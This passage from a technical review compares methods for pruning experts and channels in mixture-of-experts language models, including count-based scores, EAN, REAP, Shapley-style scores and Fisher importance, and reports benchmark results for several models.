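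When pruning by count fails completely, the cause may be the loss of a super expert. Ali and colleagues and Aleksandrov and colleagues both found that super experts can have low counts, so pruning by count can delete them. This could explain why Qwen3-30B-A3B solved no GSM8K problems after Liu and colleagues deleted half its experts according to counts on web text. When they used EAN instead, the model solved 65.6%. EAN also favours heavily used experts, but an extreme output would raise an expert's score.

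In *Less is MoE*, He, Zou and colleagues (2026) calibrated on 128 reasoning examples and deleted half of Qwen3-30B-A3B's experts by token count, after which the model scored 2.8% on GSM8K. Lasby and colleagues calibrated on 1,024 longer samples of mathematics text and got 87.1%. The smaller sample may have led to worse choices of which experts to delete. But He and colleagues' intact model scored only 61.9%, and deleting half of its experts by a different measure raised this to 93.4%. Their test must therefore depend on something besides mathematical ability, such as how the model presents its answer, and the 2.8% may overstate how much ability the model lost.

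### Predicting displacement but not loss

Liu and colleagues seem to contradict the evidence that statistics that take little compute predict importance poorly. When they left the rerouting term out of their exact calculation of the damage, usually only about 5% of the deletions changed. The score without that term is gate-weighted EAN, which is one such statistic.

The apparent conflict comes from two definitions of "damage". In their calculation it means displacement, whereas Ding and colleagues and Engmann and colleagues measured changes in the loss. A score can predict displacement almost perfectly and still predict the loss badly, because displacement is only loosely related to the model's output scores, as Engmann and colleagues found.

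The low-compute score and the exact calculation also agree partly because both add up a quantity over the same tokens, so an expert with few tokens tends to rank low on both.

In the tests, measuring displacement accurately was not enough to prune well. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, with calibration text matched to each task, gate-weighted EAN had the worst average rank of the nine pruning scores. The model got 50.0% on GSM8K after pruning by gate-weighted EAN and 58.5% after pruning by REAP. But in Qwen3-30B-A3B with half of the experts removed, gate-weighted EAN tied for the best rank.

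### Deleting many experts at once

All of these scores rate each expert as if the rest of the model would stay intact. Suppose that removing expert A raises the loss by 0.01 nats and removing expert B also raises it by 0.01, but removing both raises it by 0.30 because each had been covering for the other. The interaction between them is

$$I_{AB} = \Delta L_{AB} - \Delta L_A - \Delta L_B = 0.30 - 0.01 - 0.01 = 0.28$$

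A score for single experts misses this term and would rate both as safe to delete.

The number of possible interactions grows much faster than the number of deleted experts. Deleting a quarter of the 128 experts in a layer removes 32 experts, which form 496 pairs. Deleting half removes 64 experts and 2,016 pairs. This may be one reason so many pruned models hold up when 25% of their experts are deleted but fail at 50%.

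Jaiswal and colleagues' results on Mixtral fit this account. They compared deleting experts all at once with deleting one per layer at a time and re-scoring the rest after each round. When they removed a quarter of the experts by EAN, perplexity was almost the same, 8.56 and 8.53. When they removed half, deleting all at once gave 14.74 and re-scoring gave 10.44, without any further training. After each round, the surviving experts have taken over tokens from the deleted ones, so an expert that was expendable at the start may have become essential.

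The difference is even larger on MMLU, where the intact model scored 60.0%. With three eighths of the experts gone, the score was 45.6% after repeated scoring and 13.6% after deletion in one step. Since guessing would give 25%, the model pruned in one step must often have failed to give a valid answer. Jaiswal and colleagues argue that pruning mainly damages the ability to follow instructions and leaves much of the model's knowledge intact. Putting worked examples in the prompt recovered a good part of the lost performance.

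Interactions can also have the opposite sign, as when two experts are useful only together. Losing one then makes the other useless, so deleting both members of one pair does less harm than deleting one member from each of two pairs. *Higher-order pruning of experts in mixture-of-experts language models* (2026) reports that routers select certain pairs together far more often than they would by chance. Pruning 40–50% of the experts breaks many of these pairs at once. The paper's method, HOPE, adds terms for pairs to the score and tends to keep experts that cooperate strongly.

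A more general solution is the Shapley value, which averages an expert's contribution over many combinations of the other experts. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Important Experts for Mixture-of-Experts Models Pruning Through a Theoretical Perspective*, estimate it by sampling. To make this practical, they stop a sampled sequence early when so few experts remain that the measurements become unstable, and they use the router's probabilities to concentrate on the more important combinations. Stopping early avoids much of the computation that Dixit and colleagues' method probably uses on partial models that barely work.

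Huang and colleagues used this method to delete a quarter of the experts in Qwen2-57B-A14B. Perplexity rose by 0.92, and the model kept over 96.4% of its average accuracy on tests without worked examples. They report that the method outperforms earlier ways of pruning experts. But simpler scores can also do well when a quarter of the experts are removed, so this result alone is not strong evidence that interactions matter.

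*SHAPE* (Zhang, 2026) proposes a Shapley-style score that needs no extra runs. In this score, the value of a set of experts is the number of times the router selects exactly that set. An expert counts as replaceable if the router often combines its usual partners with some other expert. Pruned models stayed competitive on several tests after losing 20% or 40% of their experts.

But this score is still based on counts. It shows that the router combines two experts with the same other experts, not that the two produce similar outputs. It may also be noisy in fine-grained models. There are about 1.4 trillion ways to choose eight experts from 128, so many of the exact sets in a small calibration sample may occur only once or twice.

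### A few channels inside an expert

Whole experts may be the wrong unit for pruning, because the channels inside an expert contribute very unequally. Ding and colleagues ranked the channels within each expert by an importance score and found that in some experts, nearly 40% of the channels held a negligible share of the total score. They also removed all of an expert's channels and then restored them, starting with the highest-ranked. For some experts, restoring a small fraction of the channels undid most of the damage.

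He and colleagues found an extreme case in Qwen1.5-MoE. They used 128 GSM8K problems to rank about 1.35 million channels by Fisher importance, which is the average squared gradient of the loss with respect to a channel's weights. Then they zeroed the top 12 channels.

| Test | Intact | 12 channels off |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 35.9 | 0.8 |
| MATH, harder mathematics problems | 13.0 | 1.1 |
| Programming | 28.6 | 10.7 |
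| BBH, a reasoning test | 30.7 | 23.6 |
| Multiple-choice knowledge tests | 59.8 | 56.7 |

He and colleagues' own measurements suggest that zeroing the 12 channels did harm by weakening the attention sink. These channels have unusually large activations, and zeroing them cut the attention that goes to the first token by about 70% in the middle layers, where the sink is strongest. Su and colleagues caused the same kind of damage by removing super experts, which also hurt long written answers most. The programming score fell too, which fits this explanation better than a specific loss of mathematical ability.

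Pruning low-ranked channels works better than pruning whole experts. He and colleagues removed half of the capacity of Qwen1.5-MoE's routed experts in different ways, using calibration text matched to each kind of test. The intact model averaged 43.3% over nine tests. The average fell to 15.7% when they deleted half of the experts by token count, and to 26.4% when they deleted half by Fisher importance. When they kept every expert and removed the lowest-ranked half of all channels, the average was 43.4%.
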